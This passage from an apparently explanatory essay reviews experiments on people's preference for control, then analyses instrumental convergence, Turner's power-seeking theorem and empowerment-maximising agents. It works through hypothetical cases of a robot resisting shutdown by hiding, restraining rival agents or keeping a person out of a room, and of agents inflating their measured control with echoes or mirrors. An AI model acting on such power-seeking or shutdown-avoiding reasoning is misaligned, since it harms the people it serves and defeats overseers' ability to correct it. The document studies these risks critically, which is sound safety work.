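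Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let participants bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. Because people overrate themselves, the researchers also recorded how likely each participant thought each answer was to be right. Given those beliefs, participants interested only in money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions. They actually did so in 64.9%, and the average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control. In an earlier version of the paper, overconfidence explained some of the departure from pure profit-seeking, but only the wish for control could explain 34% of it.

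The largest of these experiments also found many people who would rather not choose. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, recruited 1,422 people online. Each made ten choices between two lotteries while a computer adjusted one prize to find a pair that the person valued equally, so that choosing between them had no practical benefit. Participants then said, at various prices, whether they would choose between the two lotteries themselves or let a stranger do it.

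| Attitude to choosing | Share of participants | Average payment, as a share of the lottery's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to choose | 53.8% | 14% |
| Would pay nothing either way | 19.1% | 0% |
| Paid to have someone else choose | 27.1% | 9% |

On average, people gave up 5.0% of the expected value to choose for themselves. The lotteries were worth less than £1.35 each, so this came to under seven pence. People might give up a much smaller or larger share to choose where they live. Freundt and colleagues recognise that the preference may depend heavily on context.

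The premium also depends on who would choose instead. It fell by half when the alternative was a coin toss, which suggests that part of it was a dislike of having another person decide. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) suggests a different motive. Its experiments in France and Japan separated the wish for independence from others, the wish for power and the wish to rely on oneself, and only the last had a significant effect. Its tasks were different, and the motives behind the premium remain unsettled.

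### Too many options

More control can also make choosing worse. Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop with either 24 jams or 6. If control is measured as the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes, the larger display offered 4.6 bits and the smaller one 2.6. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of those who stopped bought a jar, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

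Later experiments often showed no such effect. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments, with about 5,000 participants, and found an average effect of virtually zero. The results varied a great deal, and in some experiments people did better with more options. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) pooled 99 observations and found that large selections caused trouble when the options were hard to compare, the task was difficult, people had no clear preferences beforehand, or they wanted to make a choice rather than browse.

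Too much choice is therefore a problem in some situations, but not always. The problem lies in the trouble of choosing among options, which a person can often avoid. A shopper who can ask for a shortlist of six can still choose any of the 24, so she loses no control and avoids most of the trouble. The findings are a reason not to force people to work through every option, but a much weaker reason to limit the options they have.

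### From what people want to what is good

The economists who ran these experiments call the value of control "intrinsic" if it goes beyond the payoff. Philosophers use the word more strictly, for value that doesn't depend on any further benefit, including a pleasant feeling. A hedonist can accept every result above and say that the participants were paying to enjoy deciding, or to avoid the annoyance of watching a stranger decide. An answer to the hedonist would have to show that people still want control when it makes no difference to how they feel. The experience machine was meant to be such a case, but status quo bias and failures of imagination make people's responses to it hard to interpret.

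Even a clear preference for control would not prove that control is good. Most people want wealth, but it doesn't follow that a person who is indifferent to it is making a mistake. How much the experiments matter depends on the theory of well-being. If a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, then control is good for the people who want it. That includes Ruth in her locked house, because her wish to be able to go out was not fulfilled. On the same theory, control is not good in this way for someone who would pay to be rid of the decision. If control is instead supposed to be good for everyone regardless of their wishes, a widespread preference for it is at most weak evidence that it is, and Crisp's evolutionary explanation is meant to weaken that evidence.

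The evidence better supports treating control as one good among several than as the only one. Most participants gave up some money to decide for themselves, but usually a modest share, and about a quarter paid to avoid deciding. Their choice to avoid deciding need not count against potential empowerment, since being able to hand over a decision and take it back later is also a form of control, but it does count against increasing people's control by making them decide everything themselves. A designer who thinks control has no value of its own can still favour it if it is useful for goals that nobody yet knows.

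## Why would control serve when the final goal is unknown?

Suppose Ruth wants a day out on Saturday but won't decide where to go until then. Her robot has to book a taxi today, either to the town or to a village. In the town she could visit the cinema, the library, the market or her sister, while the village has only a garden centre. She will have time for one visit. If the robot knows nothing about her wishes, it should book the taxi to the town, because she is more likely to find what she wants among four options than one.

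Much of the case for control depends on this kind of reasoning, which applies to a machine's goals as well as a person's.

### The town or the village

A score from 0 to 1 can represent how much Ruth will want to be at each place on Saturday. If the five scores are independent and every value is equally likely, each place has the same chance of coming top, so the best one is in the town with probability 4/5. The best of $n$ such scores averages $n/(n+1)$, which gives 0.8 for the town and 0.5 for the village. If Ruth had made up her mind before the robot booked the taxi, she could have chosen among all five places, but her average would still have been only 0.83.

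| Places to choose from | Control in bits | Average score of the best place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.94 |

With these scores, each extra bit adds less than the one before. If Ruth instead wants something rare, with a one in a thousand chance of being in any given place, every extra bit almost doubles her chance of finding it.

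The options help only if Ruth knows what she wants by the time she has to choose. If she picked a place in the town at random, she would average 0.5, as in the village. The advantage also depends on how the scores are distributed. If only the garden centre could be worth anything to her, the town would still give her 2 bits of control but be worth 0, while the village would give her 0 bits and be worth 0.5 on average. If the four places in the town were identical branches of one café, she would score them all the same, and the town would be worth no more than the village.

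### The same means for different ends

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still cause harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design would try to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. For example, a robot whose only goal is to clean plates would have a reason to protect itself even without a fear of death, because it couldn't clean plates if it were broken. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted", so designers may be able to prevent them.

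In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more careful version of the general claim, known as instrumental convergence. He wrote that some means improve an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". This allows for exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible, and one that aims to be as unintelligent as possible.

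Other researchers objected that machines need not share the human instinct for power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) responded in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* with a mathematical theory that assumes no instincts. They started from a set of states and actions and asked which actions are optimal for most of the reward functions an agent might have.

### What the theorem covers

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as the best reward it could collect from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions:

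$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total that the best policy earns under reward function $R$ with discount factor $\gamma$. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If Ruth stays permanently at whichever place she picks, the town has a power of 0.8 and the village 0.5.

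These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If only the garden centre ever had a reward, the village would have more power than the town. The theorem avoids this problem by considering every rearrangement of the rewards. Suppose five different scores, such as 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, are assigned to the five places in every possible order. In 96 of the 120 orders, the highest score falls in the town. The count is the same for any other five different scores, so the theorem needs no assumption about how likely each score is. Turner and colleagues say that one option beats another for "most" reward functions when, whatever the rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour the first option as favour the second.

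Their main theorem compares two sets of outcomes in which an agent could end up permanently. Suppose the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping some states for others turns the smaller set into part of the larger. For most reward functions, in the sense just given, it is optimal to end up in the larger set. A robot that is switched off stays in a single state, while a working robot could end up in many different states, so optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, where the game ends when a ghost catches the player, staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

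The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states and actions, and the agent always knows which state it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy.
- Only the average reward over the long run counts, so rewards on the way make no difference.
- The larger set contains an exact copy of the smaller one, and neither shares states with any other outcome that could be the best.

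Turner and colleagues prove similar results for every discount factor, but these results require symmetries that few environments have. They also acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that agents in most real tasks see only part of the situation. They expect their conclusions to carry over, but don't claim to have proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

Counting rearrangements is also weak evidence about any particular machine, because designers don't choose a reward function by shuffling scores. The one they choose could be an exception. Turner and colleagues accept this, but suspect that reward functions without bad incentives are hard to write.

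Seeking power can even lengthen an agent's route to its goal. In one of their examples, an agent can go to a state from which it can reach three final outcomes, or to a state that leads to only two of them. The first state has a power of 0.75 and the second 0.67. But in two-thirds of cases the agent does better to go to the second, because the route through the first is longer and the agent needs it only if the third outcome is the best.

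Power also includes options that the agent cannot find. Some choice of numbers would win Ruth the lottery, but that doesn't give her the power to win it in the ordinary sense. Turner and colleagues suggest averaging over the best policies that an agent knows, instead of the best that exist. Empowerment needs a similar correction. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell points out that some string of characters, sent over the internet today, would give its sender billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. A naive calculation of channel capacity would treat the sender as already having that money.

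Empowerment can miss differences in control that power detects. Suppose Ruth can have soup or salad for lunch and fish or pie for dinner. At home she chooses each meal freely, but at her sister's, soup for lunch means fish for dinner and salad means pie. She has 1 bit of control over lunch and 1 bit over dinner in both houses, but she can have soup and then pie only at home. Turner and colleagues give an abstract example of this kind and suggest that measuring control over whole sequences of states might solve this problem.

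### How much reward does control guarantee?

The theorem about power isn't stated in bits, the unit in which empowerment is measured. Salge and colleagues had conjectured that empowerment would help an agent with a wide range of tasks. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove a version of this conjecture for worlds with a finite number of separate states.

Their agent first learns a set of skills without any reward. It then receives a reward function and uses whichever skill earns the most under it, but it can't learn new ones. The rewards of different states are independent and normally distributed around zero, and in the simplest case they all have the same variance, equal to the number of states. Under these conditions,

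$$J(s)\;\geq\;\frac{I(Z;S_+\mid s)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}},\qquad c\approx 0.8$$

$J(s)$ is the average reward from the best skill when the agent starts in state $s$. $I(Z;S_+\mid s)$ is the agent's effective empowerment, measured here in nats. One bit is about 0.69 nats, so each bit guarantees an average reward of about 0.34.

The proof has two steps. First, the skills can't carry much information about later states unless they lead to different mixtures of states. Second, a skill that leads to an unusual mixture often gives a different reward from the average skill, and an agent that can choose its skill benefits from the difference. For the town, counting only the five places as states, the formula guarantees an average of at least 0.69. This guarantee is loose, since the true average is about 2.3, and it gets looser as the number of skills grows.

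A state with a higher guarantee can still be the worse choice. Two perfectly reliable destinations give more control than three that the agent hits 80% of the time (1 bit against 0.66). But with scores from 0 to 1 again, the average reward is 0.667 for the two and 0.675 for the three. (Ji and colleagues use a hit rate of 77% in their own example. At that rate the three destinations come out ahead only because the calculation gives rewards a wider spread when there are more destinations.)

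The guarantee doesn't carry over to continuous worlds with smooth rewards, meaning rewards that change by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. Suppose Ruth's electric armchair can stop at 1,024 positions, all within a centimetre of the middle one, which gives her 10 bits of control. If moving the chair a centimetre changes her comfort by at most 0.01, the best position is at most 0.02 better than the worst. Ji and colleagues prove that control in a continuous world can be unlimited while the benefit of choosing is close to zero. The same problem arose in the town with four identical cafés, where the outcomes were distinguishable but Ruth had no reason to prefer one to another.

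The guarantee can also fail in a discrete world if rewards vary more in some directions than in others, where a direction is a way of trading some states off against others. The guarantee depends on the direction in which rewards vary least. If the variance there falls to a quarter, the guarantee halves, and if it falls to zero, the guarantee disappears. Ji and colleagues prove that an agent can have any number of distinct skills and still gain nothing from choosing among them. This happens in the town when only the garden centre has a reward, because the reward then varies only at a place that Ruth can't reach from the town.

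Ruth's home doesn't meet the conditions for the guarantee. Positions in it are continuous, small movements rarely matter to her, and she cares far more about reaching the garden than about most other things she could do. The two negative results are worst cases, so they show that high control can fail to help in such a world, but not that it usually does. Choosing the variables carefully would make control more likely to help, but that choice again requires some idea of what Ruth cares about.

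### From the machine's control to Ruth's

Cannell uses instrumental convergence to argue for human empowerment. His argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with intellectual abilities as broad as a person's. He claims that at least one of these statements must be true:

1. In realistic environments, agents with different goals do not converge on seeking empowerment.
2. Approximate empowerment is not a useful motivation for an AGI.
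3. An AGI will not learn models of itself and others.
4. The difference between an altruistic AGI and a selfish one comes down to whose empowerment it maximises.

Cannell considers convergence well supported, and infers that approximate empowerment is useful. He also finds it obvious that a powerful AGI will need a model of the world that includes itself and people. He describes a selfish AGI as one that predicts possible futures, locates itself in them, and passes its own predicted state to a module that estimates control. An altruistic AGI passes on people's predicted states instead. More control would help Ruth with her long-term goals, whatever they are.

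The argument works only if the list covers every possibility, and it may not. Someone could accept convergence, the usefulness of empowerment and the need for models of other people, and still doubt that the same module would work for Ruth. A robot that overestimates its own strength finds out when it fails to open a door, but it may never find out that it has overestimated Ruth's strength, because she may not try the door.

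Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a related doubt in the comments on Cannell's essay. He has a concept of empowerment, but has no idea how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. An AGI that had learned the concept from everyday examples might have the same trouble applying it to an unfamiliar future. Byrnes would prefer people to work out the formula themselves and teach it to the machine with many worked examples.

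Instrumental convergence also doesn't make a machine altruistic. A plate-washing robot has reason to increase its own control, but it has reason to increase Ruth's only if this helps it wash plates. Designers would have to build in concern for Ruth. Cannell accepts that even an altruistic AGI would at first seek power for itself, to help people later. He calls this "probably bad news", because people would find it very difficult to tell an altruistic AGI from a selfish one by its words or actions.

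Cannell also considers Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good guide once it becomes a target. He replies that, over a long enough horizon, the best plans for almost all reasonable goals follow the same path, and that empowerment estimates this path directly. The theorem of Turner and colleagues partly supports this, but the negative results in *The Geometry of Empowerment* count against it as a general claim. These results hold for every discount factor below 1, so a longer horizon alone doesn't restore the link between control and reward.

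### Wanting things for their own sake

Cannell has a further reason to expect that empowering people would give them most of what they value. He thinks that curiosity and the human drives for power, knowledge, status and even fun derive from empowerment, with sexual attraction the main exception. Animals can't plan their whole lives around reproduction, so they evolved motives that keep their options open.

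Byrnes replied that this could mean two things. People might have an innate desire for empowerment and learn during their lives that status and fun are ways to get it. Or their genes might make them want status and fun directly, because these tended to empower their ancestors and so helped them leave more descendants. Byrnes accepts the evolutionary version but rejects the idea that people want fun only as a means to empowerment. Children and young animals play long before they have any reason to think it will empower them.

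Cannell answered that he meant people act as though they were maximising empowerment, as bacteria do when they follow a trail of sugar, not that they consciously pursue it. He added that people may also have a more direct sense of what empowers them, since they learn the usefulness of money so quickly.

This answer explains where the drives came from but does not resolve Byrnes's objection. Ruth may enjoy cards because play once helped her ancestors survive, but she now wants the game itself. If an hour of bookkeeping would increase her future control more than an hour of cards, an AI that maximises her control has reason to steer her towards the bookkeeping.

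Cannell and Byrnes also disagree about the values that have least to do with control. Cannell thinks these are the most likely to change as humanity changes, so misstating them or fixing them permanently in an AI's goals could be disastrous. Byrnes replies that these values determine what kind of future people end up with, because two civilisations could be equally powerful and use their power for entirely different things. He accepts that values may change, but argues that people care how they change, and an AI that maximises control has no reason to care.

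### Can a means be the final goal?

Ruth has 2 bits of control when she arrives in the town on Saturday morning. Once she walks into the cinema she has none, because there is time for only one visit. An AI that maximises her control throughout the day therefore has reason to keep her in the square until all four places close, because from there she can still choose any of them. Her average score would then be 0 instead of 0.8. The options were valuable because she could use one of them, but an agent whose final goal is control treats using one as a loss.

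Using an option often opens others. A meal costs money but keeps Ruth strong enough to go out, so the AI would not object to it. The conflict arises over things that open no further options, such as a last holiday or an expensive present.

Byrnes made the same objection, crediting another reader, Charlie Steiner. An AI that tried to empower him would want him to accumulate resources and never spend them, and would want him to want this. Ruth's wishes don't affect how much she could do today, but they affect how much she will be able to do next year, because a generous person ends up with less money. The AI therefore has a reason to make her less generous.

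Cannell replied that thinking about the long term does favour saving over spending, and that designers could adjust the AI's discount rate to match people's own. He also thought that an AGI more capable than people would do better to create wealth for them than to brainwash them into creating it. But changing the discount rate would not get Ruth out of the square, because 2 bits at every step add up to more than 0 bits at every step at any discount rate, and the AI still gives no weight to what she does with her options. The brainwashing argument depends on how much effort each option takes, so it fails wherever changing a person's wishes is easy. Cannell's other suggestion, to use learned human values for short-term pleasures, would help, but it adds a goal other than control.

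Designers could instead have the AI maximise Ruth's control on a particular date and ignore what she does with it afterwards. She could spend her savings freely from that date on, but until then the AI would have reason to discourage any spending that would leave her with fewer options when the date came. The plan makes sense only because people expect Ruth to use her control for something else.

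Control is also less useful as a guide once the robot knows something about Ruth's wishes. Suppose she wants to visit exactly one of the five places. If all five are equally likely, booking the town gives her an 80% chance of getting what she wants. If she has been talking about roses all week, the garden centre might be 70% likely, and the robot should book the village. The village becomes the better choice once that probability passes 50%. A robot that treats control as a means would then change the booking, but a robot with control as its final goal would still send her to the town even if it were 99% sure that she wanted roses.

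## What do agents that maximise their own control do, and where do they fail?

The earliest agents that maximised their own empowerment worked in worlds small enough for a computer to calculate the control available in every state. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* lists grid worlds in which such agents moved to the middle of rooms and mazes, used keys, blocked lava and escaped predators. Balancing a pole is another standard case. An agent that drives a pendulum has the most control when the pendulum points straight up, because a small push can then send it either way. The agent therefore has reason to swing the pendulum up and keep it there. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues put a key at the top of a hallway and closed parts of a grid to any agent without it. Their agent fetched the key and went to the middle of the grid, where it had the most control. These results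 fit the theory, but the worlds were simple, and the agents often had a correct model of them from the start.

### Gaining and spending control in Crafter

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji et al., October 2026) looked for the same kind of behaviour in worlds too large for exact calculation, including Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter. At each step, the agent receives 1,345 numbers describing the game and chooses one of 17 actions, such as collecting a resource, crafting a tool or drinking. The game defines 22 achievements, such as collecting wood and defeating enemies. The agents got no reward for these, but the researchers counted them to measure progress.

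Each game has two phases. For the first 100 steps, one policy gains control by moving the agent towards states with high potential empowerment. For up to 900 further steps, a second policy uses that control by carrying out a skill picked at random. When the researchers instead trained the skills only from the start of the game, the agents earned few achievements, probably because an agent can't tell how much it could do with a crafting table until it has practised next to one.

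After a billion steps of training, the agents unlocked 7 to 8 of the 22 achievements per game. The best earlier method without an external reward had reached about 5.5 with the same amount of training. In one game, the agent collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword in the first phase. From that point, it made a pickaxe, planted a tree, collected stone, built a furnace, defeated an enemy or went to sleep, depending on which skill it used. Early in training, agents also surrounded themselves with plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night. The researchers call this building a house. They show selected examples from all five training runs but don't report how often it happened.

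The comparison with earlier methods slightly favours this agent, because the billion steps exclude those it takes to learn what it could do from a given point. It learns this by trying other skills from a saved copy of the game, which adds about nine steps for every ten counted. These trials also require a world that can be copied, which rules out a physical robot.

The number of achievements doesn't follow control very closely either. The reward for the skills includes a correction that makes the total a valid estimate of control but discourages exploration, so the researchers left it out at first and phased it in later. Without the correction, agents unlocked more than 9 achievements, far more than agents trained with it throughout, but the total was no longer a valid estimate of control. Part of the score therefore comes from encouraging exploration early in training.

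To compare control with reward, Ji and colleagues trained another agent that received 1 point for every step it stayed alive. It learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting. The agents that maximised control did both, dodging or killing zombies and skeletons while they gathered materials. However, rewarding an agent only for survival gives it little reason to craft complex items such as a furnace. A harder test would be a comparison with an agent rewarded for the game's achievements, but the researchers don't report one. Their results show that maximising control can produce varied and useful behaviour without a specified task, but not that it works as well as a reward written for the game.

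### Toys and empty conversations

A panel with 1,024 settings gives a robot 10 bits of control, while a choice between two doors gives it 1 bit. As in the earlier example of the prisoner with a thousand light switches, the measure can give too much weight to trivial options. A robot that maximises it will stay at the panel unless something within its horizon offers more settings.

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, compares this to the pull of computer games, which respond to the player immediately and predictably. He describes other ways for an agent to gain control with little effort. A robot with a notebook can fill it with random letters, because anyone who reads the page can tell exactly what the robot did. A page of 100 letters gives it 470 bits of control. Two robots can also send each other meaningless messages. If each robot's reply depends predictably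 on the message it received, each robot controls the reply it gets. With 1,024 possible messages, both have 10 bits of control over the next reply, although neither has learned or done anything useful.

Belikov thinks the agent probably can't solve this problem alone, so he proposes changing its surroundings. For example, if every action drains a robot's battery and a low battery makes its motors unreliable, the robot's control will shrink as the battery runs down, which gives it a reason to leave the panel and recharge. Belikov expects a cycle like that of an animal, which looks for food, plays and returns to its base. Other agents might also help by interfering with the panel or competing for it, but this would fail if they behaved predictably or if each agent settled down with its own toy.

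Belikov has not yet run these proposed experiments. Even if they work, the robot may go back to the panel after recharging, because a battery limits how long it can play without a break but doesn't make washing up more attractive than the panel.

### Tremors, echoes and mirrors

Some agents raise their estimated control with movements too small to matter. Take a single quantity, such as a robot's position along a line, and suppose that both the effect of its actions and the noise follow a bell curve. The robot's control over the quantity is then

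$$C=\frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_N^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_A$ is how widely its actions can spread the result and $\sigma_N$ is the spread of the noise. If the noise is a tenth of a millimetre, a robot that moves about by a metre has 13.3 bits of control, and one that trembles by a centimetre has 6.6. Moving a hundred times as far only doubles the score. Without any noise, both have infinite control.

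The simulated ant that scored well by making tiny movements could use 42 variables, including its joint angles. Ji and colleagues' main remedy was to add random noise to the states that the classifier receives when it learns to tell skills apart, while the ant still receives the exact state. If the noise in the example above is 5 centimetres, the metre of movement is still worth 4.3 bits, but the centimetre of trembling is worth only 0.03.

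Noise wasn't enough. The version of the method closest to the definition of empowerment still failed, and the ant hardly went anywhere. Ji and colleagues got it to move to the middle of the arena by training the classifier on pairs of moments from all over each episode. This gave the classifier more varied examples, but what it estimates is no longer exactly empowerment. They also had to restrict the classifier's form. A more flexible classifier gave the ant a higher score but worse behaviour. In a related task, where the ant has to control a ball, the ball reached 280 of the arena's 576 squares with the flexible classifier and 539 with the restricted one.

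Continuous actions create a similar problem, because an agent can increase its control without limit by making larger movements. Belikov's fix is to cap the size of the actions. Both fixes depend on the task. A robot that clears a table can ignore differences of a few millimetres, but one that threads a needle can't, so someone has to choose the noise level for each task.

Control over observations is easy to inflate even without small movements. Cannell describes an agent in a text world that finds an "echo" command, which prints whatever the agent types. The agent then has almost complete control over what it reads, though nothing else has changed. A mirror has the same effect in a three-dimensional world. Suppose a robot's arm has 1,024 positions and its camera can't see the arm directly. When the robot faces a blank wall, moving the arm doesn't change the picture, so it has 0 bits of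 control over what it sees. Putting a mirror on the wall raises this to 10 bits, because the camera then sees a different picture for each arm position.

This weakens the claim that control is harder to fake than reward. Ring and Orseau's delusion box lets an agent choose its own observations, so an agent that maximised control over them would have as much reason to use the box as one that maximised reward. Cannell's remedy is to measure control over the state of the world, as predicted by the agent's own model. The arm's position is part of that state whether or not the camera can see it, so the agent gains nothing extra from the mirror. The remedy depends on the accuracy of the agent's model, and it doesn't help with the notebook, because the letters on the page are part of the world.

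### Control that the agent never uses

Ruth keeps her savings in a safe with a six-digit code. A calculation of control based on how the safe actually works counts the savings as already under the robot's control, because one of the million codes it could type opens the door. By that measure, the robot would gain nothing by learning the code. The same problem arises with Cannell's string of characters worth billions in cryptocurrency.

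Basing the calculation on what the robot knows solves this case. Any code it types then has a one in a million chance of working, so the savings add almost nothing to its control. The same change doesn't solve the cryptocurrency case, because public information already determines the right string and the agent lacks only the computing power to find it. Cannell therefore suggests that an agent needs a realistic model of itself, including the limits on what it can compute. Ji and colleagues' method has a similar effect, because it counts only skills the agent has learned.

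Agents also have a reason to hoard the control they really have, like the AI that would keep Ruth in the town square all day. If the robot has one roll of tape, enough to mend any one of eight broken things, then to maximise its control it should leave the tape in the drawer, unless mending something, such as the kettle, opens up other options. The agents in Crafter did use up their wood, but a crafting table made from it lets an agent make tools, which increase its control again.

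Ji and colleagues deal with hoarding by making the agent switch from gaining control to using it after 100 steps, whether or not that is a good moment. The skills that use this control are trained only to produce results that the classifier can tell apart. A robot trained this way would use the tape, but it would have no reason to prefer mending the kettle to taping it to a table.

It is more useful to give the agent a goal once it has gained control. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) suggest a controller of this kind for groups of agents in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. It would first bring a group to high empowerment and then steer it towards an outside goal, but they haven't built it yet. In such a system, control is again only a means to a goal that has to come from somewhere else.

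### Noise and unpredictable company

Suppose the robot can put a chair in any of four places. If nobody else touches the chair, this gives the robot 2 bits of control. If Ruth comes in afterwards half the time and moves the chair to one of the four places at random, the robot's control falls to 0.45 bits. It could recover most of the loss by working in an empty room or by keeping Ruth out of this one.

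The same calculation makes unpredictable places unattractive in general. A kitchen full of children may offer a robot more to do than an empty cellar, but if the robot can't predict what the children will do, the cellar may give it more control. A robot that avoids the kitchen also learns less about how kitchens work.

There are partial remedies. A robot that can react to what it sees could put the chair back each time, if it has the last move. Researchers have also combined control with curiosity, for instance by having one part of an agent look for surprises while another tries to bring them under control. Cannell thinks that an agent with a long enough horizon would be curious anyway, because learning now gives it more control later. Curiosity has the opposite weakness. Belikov notes that an agent rewarded for its own prediction errors can get stuck watching a source of random noise, so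 designers who combine curiosity with control have to decide how much each should count.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote found that agents that maximised empowerment stayed near one of two unreliable food sources. They attribute this to the agents looking only five steps ahead, when the other source was eight steps away. The behaviour therefore need not mean that such agents avoid uncertainty. A horizon of ten steps would have covered the distance, but the researchers thought it would take too much computation.

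### Who decides which variables count?

In Crafter, Ji and colleagues measured control over 12 numbers that describe what the agent is carrying. They left out its health so that the agent would gain nothing from being able to injure itself. The agent can still see its health when it chooses an action, and it has a reason to look after itself because it can't collect anything once dead.

They made a similar choice in each of the other worlds:

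| World | Control measured over | How the agent gains control | How it spends control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant and ball in a closed arena | All 42 variables | It walks to the middle of the arena. | It walks off in different directions. |
| The same arena | The position of the ball | It walks up to the ball. | It kicks the ball in different directions. |
| Gripper and three blocks | The positions of the blocks | It moves in behind the blocks. | It knocks them in different directions. |
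| Craftax-Classic | What the agent is carrying | It gathers materials and makes tools. | It builds, mines and crafts. |

The first two rows use the same ant body and arena. The ant and the ball start in different places, but the list of variables matters more. When the list includes all 42 variables, the ant can gain control without touching the ball, but when it includes only the ball's position, the ant has no control until it can move the ball. The choice of variables probably raised the score in Crafter too. Several achievements consist of collecting or making something the agent can carry, so an agent that maximises control over what it carries already has a reason to pursue them. If the earlier methods had no such hint, part of the lead over them comes from the choice of variables.

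This still requires the kind of judgement that a universal objective was supposed to avoid. Ji and colleagues had to decide that possessions count and injuries don't, although they were spared from deciding whether wood is better than stone.

Choosing the variables would be harder in a house. If the designers of Ruth's robot measure control over the doors, the robot scores higher when it can open and shut them, even while Ruth is trying to get out. If they include Ruth's position, it scores higher when it can move her from room to room. If they leave her out, changes in her situation count only when they affect a variable on the list. The designers need to know what is good for Ruth before they can choose the variables well, and they can't learn that from the formula. Ji and colleagues describe the objective as sensitive to how an agent represents the world, and leave open how to choose the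 representation.

### Shutdown and rivals

A robot that is switched off has no control. Suppose Ruth's robot has 3 bits of control while it is running, and Ruth turns it off for eight hours every night. Its average over the day is then 2 bits. If its objective is to raise this average, it should accept any arrangement that keeps it running all night and leaves it with more than 2 bits. Hiding in the cellar might achieve this. Telling the robot that Ruth needs to sleep wouldn't change what it should do, because its objective doesn't include her sleep.

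The robot has this reason to resist only if its model includes the possibility of being switched off. Cannell points out that the simplest form of empowerment treats the agent as if it were outside the world and its commands always got through. An agent with that model wouldn't notice that being unplugged reduces its control, so it would do nothing to prevent it. This offers designers little protection, though. Cannell expects any capable agent to need a model of itself as part of the physical world, and that model would include its power supply.

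The agents in Crafter learned to avoid and kill zombies and skeletons, which could end their control. No person in the game was trying to switch the agents off, so the experiment doesn't show how such an agent would treat an operator. But the objective doesn't distinguish between a zombie and an operator if both can end the agent's control.

Agents with other goals also have reason to seek power, according to the instrumental convergence argument, but only as far as it helps them reach those goals. A plate-washing robot that already controls the sink, the cupboards and its charger has little to gain from controlling the front door. It may even give up some power if that gets the plates clean sooner. An agent that maximises its own empowerment has power as its final goal, so it values control of the front door for its own sake, and no number of clean plates can make up for losing it. Cannell,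 who wants AI to maximise people's control, regards an AI that maximises only its own control as the pure form of a dangerous AI, which is indifferent to people.

An agent that maximises its own control treats other agents mainly as obstacles or tools. The calculation that Shah and colleagues use counts every other agent's actions as noise, as it did Ruth's when she moved the chair. In the formula for a single quantity, an agent has 2 bits of control if $\sigma_A^2$ is 15 and $\sigma_N^2$ is 1. If a rival's actions raise $\sigma_N^2$ to 5, the agent has only 1 bit left, so it could double its control by stopping the rival from acting.

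Shah and colleagues simulated two such agents, each turning its own pendulum, with an elastic tendon joining the pendulums' tips. Each agent tries to maximise control over the angle of its own pendulum. When one agent is much stronger, it tends to swing its pendulum upright and hold it there, while the tendon's pull constrains the weaker agent. When the agents are similarly strong, both pendulums can be upright together. Each agent then has a lot of control, though generally less than a dominant agent has.

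The stronger agent may restrain the weaker one only as a side effect of trying to get its own pendulum upright, but the weaker agent is restrained either way. The outcome also depends on whose control an agent maximises. When Shah and colleagues had one agent maximise the other's control instead of its own, the other got its pendulum upright, including in cases where it was too weak to do so alone.

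In larger groups, agents can maximise their own control without any one of them dominating the others. Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 equally strong agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn the way their neighbours are going. When the agents had no other motive, the whole flock soon moved in one direction, and each agent lost most of its control over its own heading. When every agent maximised its own control, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and the agents' average control stayed much higher.

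The outcome again depends on which variables count. In an earlier model by Charlesworth and Turner, agents tried to keep open as many different future views of their surroundings as they could, and they formed a single flock that moved together. The two objectives differ in other ways, but Shah and colleagues stress that it matters what an agent senses. Limited energy could also change the outcome. Belikov suggests that agents short of energy might stop answering each other's messages, which would save energy for the agent that stops and reduce the other's control.

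The pendulum and flock simulations are very different from a household, and neither includes a person. If they are any guide, the risk is greatest when one side is much stronger than the other, as a very capable AI would be relative to people. Carefully choosing which variables an agent tries to control wouldn't remove this risk. Each pendulum agent measured control only over its own angle, and the stronger one still held the weaker one back. A robot that maximised control only over its own position in the hall could have the same kind of reason to keep Ruth out of the hall.

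## Can an AI help a person by maximising that person's control?

A robot that maximises its own control may have reason to keep Ruth out of the hall, while one that maximises hers has reason to clear the hall for her. The second objective is human empowerment. Without trying to work out what Ruth wants, the robot looks at each step for the action $a_R$ that gives her the most control:

$$\max_{a_R}\;\max_{p(a_H)}\; I(A_H;S'\mid s,a_R)$$

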